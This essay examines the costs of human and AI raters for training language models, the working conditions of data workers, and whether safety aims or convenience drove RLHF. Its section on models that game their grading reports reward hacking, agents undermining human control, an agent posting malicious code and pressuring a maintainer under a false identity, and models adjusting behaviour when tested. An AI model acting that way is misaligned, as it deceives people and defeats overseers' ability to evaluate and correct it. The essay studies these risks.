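*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois et al., 2023) reports paying $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers on Mechanical Turk, or 30 cents each, and a median wage of $21 an hour. If all the money went to the workers and the median was typical, a comparison took about 51 seconds, or less if some of the money went to Mechanical Turk in fees. The requests were simple, the answers were at most a few hundred words long, and workers did not have to write anything, so it makes sense that they were faster than the summarization raters.

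The $3,000 paid only for the training labels. Testing each finished model on 805 requests cost another $242. The researchers reported human judgments of ten models, which would cost $2,420 at that price, nearly as much as the training labels. A team trying many training methods has to pay for such tests repeatedly and wait days for the results.

### AI raters for less than a cent

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm to avoid most of these costs by using AI raters, which are language models that make comparisons in place of people. Each AI rater received guidelines and some worked examples. The researchers often put several comparisons in one prompt to avoid paying for the model to process the same guidelines each time. Having a person rank several answers saves money in much the same way, because the person reads the request only once.

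The researchers made 13 AI raters by varying the model, the wording and the examples. Labels from these raters cost $6 per 1,000 for training and $12 per 1,000 for testing. An experiment with 10,000 training labels and one test therefore cost about $70, compared with their figure of $3,150 for human raters, which is why they claimed that AI raters were 45 times cheaper. Each training comparison of two texts cost 0.6 cents, slightly less than the notional price of comparing two Atari clips in 2017.

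The AI raters agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Before the researchers added deliberate errors, the group of AI raters matched the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. The cheap AI labels were also a good substitute for human labels when choosing between training methods, because they ranked the methods in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean the same order).

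They were less good for training a model that people would use:

| Labels used in training | How often people preferred the model to an older OpenAI model |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Human raters | 55% |
| One AI rater, GPT-4 with fixed instructions | 50% |
| Mixed group of AI raters, with a quarter of answers reversed | 43% |

The 45-fold saving applies to the mixed group, whose labels did not improve the model. The researchers had made this group inconsistent to mimic people. Labels from the single GPT-4 rater produced a little over half the improvement that human labels did. The researchers suggested developing a method with AI raters and then paying for human labels to train the final model.

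Buying more labels from AI raters helps to average out their random errors, but not their systematic preferences. For $3,000, a team could buy 500,000 labels from the mixed group, compared with 10,000 from people. But Dubois and colleagues found that their AI raters favoured whichever answer came first, and favoured text written by the same model as the rater. The researchers showed the answers in random order, which prevents the first preference from consistently helping one model but does not address the second. The AI raters also shared people's preference for longer answers.

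The AI raters were also much more capable than the model they were helping to train. The researchers recognised that a team may not always have such a model. For example, a company training the most capable model in existence has no better one to use.

### What people still judge for pay

A program can test whether code runs, but there is still no such test for whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

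The article follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer who lost work to AI and then took a job through Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, along with an ideal answer to each and a long list of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

A set of criteria costs much more than a comparison, but a language model can apply it many times. Suppose a set takes three hours to write and costs $135, at the $45 an hour that first drew Katya to the work. If a model uses it to grade 1,000 answers, the writer's pay comes to 13.5 cents per answer, not counting the cost of reviewing the criteria and running the model. Paying the same person to spend three minutes comparing two answers would cost $2.25 each time.

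People also still rate answers directly. On her next project, Katya judged whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone in conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Other work requires rare expertise. In the AITraining.jobs listing *Geophysics Expert*, Mercor offered $80 to $90 an hour to design and review tests of how well AI models interpret mineral exploration data.

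The highest advertised rates are far above any wage in the earlier projects. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported offers of $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

More typical offers are much lower. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms, with a typical range of $35 to $150. Its *AI Training Coding Jobs* gave a median of $60 for coding work, half the top rate that PYMNTS reported for software engineers.

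Advertised pay also varies widely between platforms for the same broad kind of work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared jobs in law, medicine and finance that were open to people in the United States. Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. The difference may partly reflect different jobs within these broad categories. Workers may also have received different amounts from those advertised, and the website can earn a commission when someone signs up through its links.

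The table puts these figures on a common scale. The 2026 rows assume that a comparison takes three minutes, although a lawyer checking a long legal argument might need much more time.

| Comparison | Time | Hourly rate | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Atari clips, 2017 | 3.6 seconds | $7.25 | 0.7 cents | Time estimated by the researchers, notional wage |
| Two summaries, 2020 | 2 minutes 47 seconds | $7.25 | 34 cents | Assumes 3,000 hours and the same notional wage |
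| Two chatbot answers, crowdworker, 2023 | About 51 seconds | $21 | 30 cents | Reported price and median wage |
| Two chatbot answers, AI rater, 2023 | Not reported | None | 0.6 cents | Reported price |
| Two texts, median advertised rate, 2026 | 3 minutes | $50 | $2.50 | Assumed time |
| Two texts, civil rights lawyer, 2026 | 3 minutes | $400 | $20 | Assumed time, top advertised rate |

The 2026 figures include only the worker's pay. An AI company that buys data through a platform also pays for the platform's costs and profit.

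### Screening, monitoring and cancelled projects

An hourly rate does not cover the time workers spend getting a job or waiting for the next one. Katya had a webcam interview with an AI called Melvin, and Mercor offered her work a few weeks later. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, paid their raters even during training.

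Two days after Katya started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat. A worker who keeps two 40-hour weeks free for a job at $45 an hour, but gets only two eight-hour days of work, would earn $720, or $9 for each hour she kept free. The buyer pays only for the hours worked, so the worker bears the cost of the interruption.

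Unstable work may affect the labels as well as the workers. Mercor's next offer to Katya included a training session on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. Because her first project had disappeared so suddenly, she accepted and kept working until she had to sleep. Raters who expect the work to end have good reason to do as much as they can while it lasts, and tired people probably judge less carefully. One worker's account can't show how common this is among the roughly 30,000 professionals Mercor says work through it each week.

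Many people who take such work have few better options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work and recent graduates with advanced degrees who are struggling to find jobs. Others work full-time and do AI training in their spare time. A platform can therefore hire skilled people for a few days at a time without paying them to stay available.

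## Did safety goals or engineering convenience drive the change?

Concern about the safety of future AI was a main reason researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind began training deep-learning systems from human comparisons, judging by what they wrote. Practical limits explain most of their later choices about raters, such as collecting labels in batches and buying one opinion per comparison. The two motives are hard to separate because Paul Christiano, who led much of the work, had already argued that making human feedback cheaper would itself help keep AI under control. People who worry about AI still disagree about whether the work made it safer.

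### Six decisions

The move from user studies to rater pipelines involved at least six decisions, and the researchers gave different reasons for them.

| Decision | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|
| Learn rewards from people (2017) | Many goals are hard to write as a formula, and a formula that is slightly wrong can produce dangerous behaviour |
| Show short clips (2017) | People compare them almost as fast as single frames, and the reward model learns much more from them |
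| Hire non-experts | In 2017, people without technical knowledge should be able to teach an agent; in 2020, the researchers could not make enough comparisons themselves |
| Collect labels in batches (2019–2020) | Simpler software, easier debugging and better checks on quality |
| Buy one label for most comparisons (2020, 2022) | More comparisons for the same money |
| Train raters closely (2020) | Earlier raters had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were average |

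Danger comes up only in the first row. The reasons for short clips, batches and single labels are time, software and money. For example, Christiano and colleagues tried single frames on the robot tasks and found that matching their results would have taken significantly more comparisons.

The close training of raters is harder to classify. Convenience doesn't explain it, because it took a great deal of the researchers' own time. OpenAI reported about 80 contractors in its announcement of the 2020 summarization work, which is a large team to train and supervise. But the training isn't clear evidence of a safety motive either, because a company that only wanted to sell a good summarizer would have had the same reason to do it.

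The switch to batches went against a safety argument made in 2017. Leike and colleagues wrote that a person who keeps judging an agent while it learns can spot and correct undesired behaviour, which they called a crucial part of any safety system. Two years later the language-model researchers gave up this continuous judging. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which announced their work, they explained that labels had to come back from Scale AI within about 30 minutes, and that they believed poor data limited their results. They also expected human labels to stay too expensive to collect in very large numbers, so it would be easy to retrain a model from scratch after each batch.

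Someone who cared only about safety might also have switched to batches, so the change doesn't by itself show that convenience took priority over safety. The raters of 2019 were judging the model's latest text when a bug made it obscene, but they had no way to stop the run. Careless labels also provide poor oversight, even when they arrive quickly.

### The case for safety

Christiano and colleagues introduced their 2017 paper with the problem of an agent that earns a high reward without doing what people want. They connected this problem to recent warnings, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about a mismatch between human values and the goals of AI systems. They wrote that communicating our real goals to agents would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns. When OpenAI announced the work, it described removing the need to write goal functions as a step towards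 safe AI, and called the project representative of its safety team's work. The DeepMind co-authors were members of that company's safety team.

The 2019 work on language models was part of a longer plan. In the announcement, the researchers said they wanted to move safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". They had in mind two techniques for questions too hard for a person to judge alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which argued better. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gets help from AI in answering them. Both need a model that can use language and learn from people's judgments, and the researchers called reward learning for language a step towards them. They also wanted training to take account of rules such as "don't lie", which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

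Ziegler and colleagues cited three proposals of this kind from 2018, by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano, Jan Leike and their colleagues. The proposal from Leike's group at DeepMind put reward models at the centre of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users intend. It divided the problem into learning a reward function that captures the user's intentions and training an agent to do well on it. So by then, some safety researchers regarded the method of the Atari experiments as the basis of a general solution. In 2019, Irving and Amanda Askell argued that AI safety needed social scientists, because a method that relies on human answers depends on how well people reason and judge, which only experiments with people can show.

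Stiennon and colleagues were more guarded in 2020, writing that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI motivated their methods "in part". A summarizer that makes up facts does little damage, and its errors are easy to spot, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous.

All these statements were meant to win people over, which weakens them as evidence. OpenAI's 2017 and 2020 announcements both ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs on this kind of work, so OpenAI had a reason to emphasise a mission that would attract applicants. The papers, written for other machine-learning researchers, include more ordinary motives. Christiano and colleagues wrote that deep reinforcement learning could have a much larger impact if it could learn goals that are hard to specify. Ziegler and colleagues said they were motivated by language tasks that have too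 few examples to imitate and no good formula for measuring success.

In 2019, the same eight people described the same experiments both as a way to advance safety techniques and as a way to handle tasks with poor data. Both descriptions can be true, and in the announcement they called the work important for capability as well as safety. But someone who reads only the paper or only the announcement will get a one-sided idea of why they did it.

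### The case for convenience

Any team that wanted deep reinforcement learning to work without a score would have faced the same obstacle as OpenAI and DeepMind, because agents practise for far longer than anyone can watch. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they had to reduce the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude. A reward model does this, short clips help, and hired raters can supply the thousands of answers still needed. A team could make all these choices without believing that AI might be dangerous.

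Stiennon and colleagues also gave a plain reason for hiring people, writing that "we have limited capacity to do comparisons". For most comparisons they paid for only one rater's judgment, although they knew that the majority vote of three raters agreed with researchers more often than a single rater did. OpenAI said in its announcement that it wanted to find out whether human feedback could improve performance on useful tasks. It also pointed out that a small model trained on feedback can beat a much larger one trained without it, so the method is a cheaper way to get a good model than making the model bigger.

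The volume of work alone did not make contractors necessary. In 2017, contractors made 700 comparisons for each of six robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games, or 42,700 in all. At four seconds each, that is about 47 hours of work, which six authors could have done in one working day each. The true total was surely higher, since researchers rarely publish every run, and few people could press keys accurately for eight hours.

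Unlike the 2017 work, the 2020 summarization project took thousands of hours of rater time. If the total was 3,000, each of the nine authors would have had to compare summaries full-time for more than eight weeks, leaving nobody to train the models. Limited capacity is therefore a good explanation for the use of hired raters in 2020, though not in 2017.

The wish to persuade other researchers also seems to have mattered in 2017. Christiano later recalled that he had considered using synthetic labels to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers. His manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people straight away would be more compelling. At the time, according to Christiano, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. Labels from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm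 were better evidence against this view than the team's own labels would have been. This reason for hiring people had little to do with either safety or convenience, though safety may have been why Christiano wanted to change other researchers' minds.

Convenience and commercial value became more important late in the period. According to Christiano, the team developed the summarization work until it seemed ready for products, and some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. That effort led to InstructGPT.

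### Cheap oversight as a safety goal

Christiano had argued that safety and convenience were connected. In *Efficient feedback*, an early post on Arbital, he discussed how to train a system to answer questions. The post is undated, but he has dated his first writing on the subject to 2015, and in this post he still treats a learned judge as something for researchers to try.

The usual method was to collect questions with human answers and train the system to imitate the answers. Christiano objected that this gives no credit to an answer that differs from the human one, even if it is just as good. It also teaches the system to answer as a person would instead of as well as it can. Such a system won't learn to answer "I don't know" to a question most people could answer, or to use stiff, formulaic language when that is the clearest it can produce. It can learn both if people score its own answers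 instead. But because the scores apply to that system's answers, they are of limited use for training the next one, and people have to keep supplying more as the system changes.

To make this practical, he proposed training a second program to predict people's ratings and using its predictions to train the first, with both learning at the same time. The 2017 experiments used this basic design. He had not decided between scores and comparisons, but he already saw that scores, unlike comparisons, would need constant adjustment as a system improved.

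He gave two reasons why cheaper feedback would help with what he called AI control. The first was that "more interaction tends to be preferable from a control perspective". If human feedback is expensive, developers will choose methods that involve people less, which he thought were generally harder to control. The second was that the expense already kept researchers from testing many ideas about control.

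On this view, reducing the cost of labels was the safety work. The 2017 abstract supports this view, since it presents the main result as reducing the cost of human oversight enough to make it practical for the most advanced systems. Christiano's post is also better evidence of motive than the announcements, because he wrote it before there was a result to publicise or a product to sell.

This reading is hard to test because it fits almost any evidence. If cheap labels are good for safety, then every cost saving looks like a safety measure. To test the reading, we need choices that someone who wanted cheap oversight for the sake of safety would make differently from someone who just wanted cheap labels.

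One such choice is what to do once labels are cheap enough. A team that mainly wanted to save money would keep looking for savings, while one that wanted oversight would move on to judgments that people find hard. By 2017, labels were already so cheap that further savings would have brought little. Christiano has said he then planned a version with language models for the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification by the end of that year, though both took about two and a half times as long as he expected. After the 2020 summarization work, OpenAI announced that it wanted to give raters AI tools so they could judge tasks that people can't easily evaluate, such as checking answers that would take a lot of research. This sequence fits the safety reading well.

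When cheap labels and faithful labels conflicted, the summarization team paid more for careful ones, which also fits the safety explanation. Collecting only one label per comparison is ambiguous evidence, because spreading a fixed budget over more comparisons may have been the best way to get an accurate reward model as well as the quickest way to get a large dataset.

InstructGPT fits the safety explanation less well. The researchers left the question of when a model should refuse a request to later work, though one might expect a project about oversight to settle that early. Prioritizing helpfulness over harmlessness in training makes more sense for a team that was improving a product and expected to deal with refusals later.

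The post is also evidence of only Christiano's motives. His matter more than most because he was the first author in 2017 and led the team in 2020, but the papers had between six and about twenty authors, and OpenAI had to pay for the raters and the computers. A researcher can want cheap oversight for safety while the employer funds the work to get a better product.

### Projects without a declared safety aim

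Another test is to look at researchers who worked on similar problems without mentioning AI risk. If they arrived at the same design, the design is not evidence of a safety motive.

The closest case is a 2019 project by Florian Böhm and colleagues, who also trained a summarizer from human judgments. As Stiennon and colleagues describe it, they learned a reward function from people's ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles, then trained a policy on it. People preferred this policy's summaries to those of a policy trained on ROUGE, the automatic word-matching score. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, who had the same central idea, called the project concurrent work and thought it examined the reward function for news articles in more detail than they had.

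Several other projects also used human feedback to train language systems. Ziegler and colleagues cite Julia Kreutzer and colleagues, who used human evaluations as rewards for machine translation in 2018. Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained a chatbot in 2019 on preferences that people showed implicitly in conversation, without asking anyone to choose between replies. Sanghyun Yi and colleagues also learned rewards from people for a dialogue system, but adapted the rewards for ordinary supervised training instead of reinforcement learning.

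Parts of OpenAI's method came from ordinary engineering. Stiennon and colleagues trace their kind of reward model to research on ranking search results, in which programs learned from people's explicit judgments or from which links they clicked. The penalty for drifting away from the original language model came from Jaques and colleagues, who in 2017 had used the rules of music theory as a reward. Worries about powerful AI do not seem to have motivated the penalty. Robotics researchers had also collected feedback from strangers on a website for PlanIt in 2014.

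Inventing the method therefore didn't require a safety motive, but OpenAI's researchers may still have had one.

The differences between the projects are more informative than the similarities. Böhm's group used ratings of 2,500 summaries, while Stiennon and colleagues gathered more than 25 times as many comparisons and spent months working with the people who made them. OpenAI's researchers also tried the method on several unrelated tasks, saying they wanted to explore learning from human feedback more generally and with more computing power. They were interested in the method and used summaries to test it. This is consistent with seeing the work as preparation for more powerful systems, but also with working at a well-funded company whose business was general-purpose models. A university group might have bought more labels too if it had had the money.

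### Did the work help safety or products?

Whatever motivated the research, by 2022 people with no interest in safety had good reason to use RLHF. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a post written soon after InstructGPT appeared, recommends the work even to readers who care only about capabilities, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his work from 2017 to 2020 against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems before they have put basic solutions into practice. Few people will listen to a warning that RLHF would fail in some subtle way if nobody has tried it. Researchers also learn more from building a system and studying its failures than from arguing about it beforehand.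 He added that alignment proposals such as debate need the same technical ingredients as RLHF.

The main objection was that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that imitation worked nearly as well, that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' profits, and that others would have developed it anyway. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and that powerful AI would arrive perhaps a few days sooner as a result.

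Others objected that RLHF hides problems because it trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad, and some bad behavior looks fine. Christiano accepted that this could happen, but he thought RLHF also made it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading the people who judge them, which researchers need in order to study the problem.

One commenter found Christiano's view of RLHF's commercial effects hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter thought RLHF was about the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that people had not noticed how much the underlying models had improved since 2020.

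Part of this disagreement was about definitions. The commenter was counting all spending on AI in 2023, which they guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion. An extra $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with such a figure. He then estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter estimated eight to sixteen. Both are guesses about the effect of the whole product, and RLHF's share of that effect is smaller and even less certain.

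They also disagreed about whether RLHF was necessary. Christiano compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and thought text-davinci-003, which was trained by reinforcement learning, was only modestly better. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that the two models may have been trained on different data. OpenAI also seems to have trained text-davinci-002 on answers that human raters had scored highly. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about the value of reinforcement learning, but little about the value of raters, since both models depended on them.

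The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies, as evidence on the other side. The commenter took it to show what happens when a company uses the next best method instead of RLHF, but that reading relied on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, can matter a great deal even if it was bound to happen. If the work did speed up AI, that harm has to be weighed against the benefits, and doesn't by itself prove that the harm was greater. This seems logically right, but if RLHF was inevitable, its early arrival brought forward the commercial benefits as well as the safety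 research, and it remains a question which benefited more from the extra time.

Christiano conceded that the most compelling argument against his work was that most of the follow-up research had not worked well with models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results at a certain model size, and he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could have worked on other things and let someone else develop RLHF. If so, products benefited from cheap human feedback years before the safety methods it was meant to support.

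Some critics doubt that RLHF was an advance on the alignment problem. In the discussion *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment?*, one of them argues that reinforcement learning was always the standard example of how hard it is to give a machine the right goal, and that RLHF doesn't differ from it in principle. An agent still pursues a reward, and the reward is still only a stand-in for what people want. The discussion also includes the view that RLHF would be one of the techniques to use if engineers had to solve the problem tomorrow. These views are compatible, because a learned reward can be a much better stand-in than a hand-written one and still fail when a capable agent pursues it hard enough.

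The participants disagreed even about the motives of people they knew. Christiano expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good regardless of what safety researchers did. The commenter replied that Schulman was motivated by safety and would probably not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

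### Models that game their grading

In September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that companies now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward. He warned that this could lead agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks, and he thought recent incidents showed that the danger was no longer just theoretical. These warnings might look like a change of mind about the method he helped to develop.

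Christiano returned to the subject in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he spoke alongside the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the two described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano cited a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a software project and used a false identity to pressure a human maintainer who got in the way. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said models can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

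These remarks are about reinforcement learning in general. An agent that writes software may get its reward from a program that checks whether the code works, rather than from a rater. The Claude example shows an agent deceiving someone to complete a task, but it doesn't show that training on human comparisons taught the agent to deceive.

The remarks do not amount to a reversal either. Christiano said in 2023 that since 2015 he had expected simple versions of the approach to run into trouble, and that they might prove totally unworkable, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of what an AI does. He could be remembering his past views too kindly. But OpenAI's 2017 announcement, which he co-wrote, already included the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. He and his co-writers knew from the beginning that an agent trained on human approval may learn to appear to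 do a task instead of doing it.

Christiano still expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's (2026) summary in the notes to a November interview, *Paul Christiano*. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. This matches his 2023 argument that RLHF was a first step that would be useful for a while but would have to lead to something better.

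### Records that could settle the matter

Published papers and memories are weak evidence of motives, because people choose what to publish and what happened later colors how they remember the past. OpenAI's internal documents from 2017 to 2022 would be much better evidence, particularly those written before anyone knew the results.

Proposals in which the researchers compared designs would be the most useful evidence. Notes on the choice between synthetic and human labels in 2017 would show whether Amodei wanted to persuade other scientists, test whether non-experts could teach an agent, or attract attention. Messages about the switch to batches would show whether anyone saw the loss of live oversight as a drawback. If nobody raised it, the safety argument for live collection probably had little influence in practice, despite what DeepMind's announcement had suggested.

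Budget requests could distinguish the researchers' motives from their employer's. OpenAI approved thousands of hours of paid summary comparisons in 2020, before it had much of a business in language models. If researchers justified the spending as progress towards debate and amplification, that would support the safety explanation, whereas a justification based on better products would support the other. Knowing when product staff first asked for the method, and why InstructGPT's training put helpfulness first, would show when commercial aims began to shape the raters' work.

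Settling the dispute about effects requires experiments rather than internal papers. A company could train two versions of one model, spending the same rater budget on comparisons for one and on carefully written answers to imitate for the other, then measure how many people keep using each version and how often each misleads them. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to make a similar comparison for summaries but couldn't afford it. Knowing when and why companies with no former OpenAI staff began their own RLHF projects would also help. The commenter who argued with Christiano asked for this evidence because, in early 2023, the only other laboratory they could name with its own rater pipeline was Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded.
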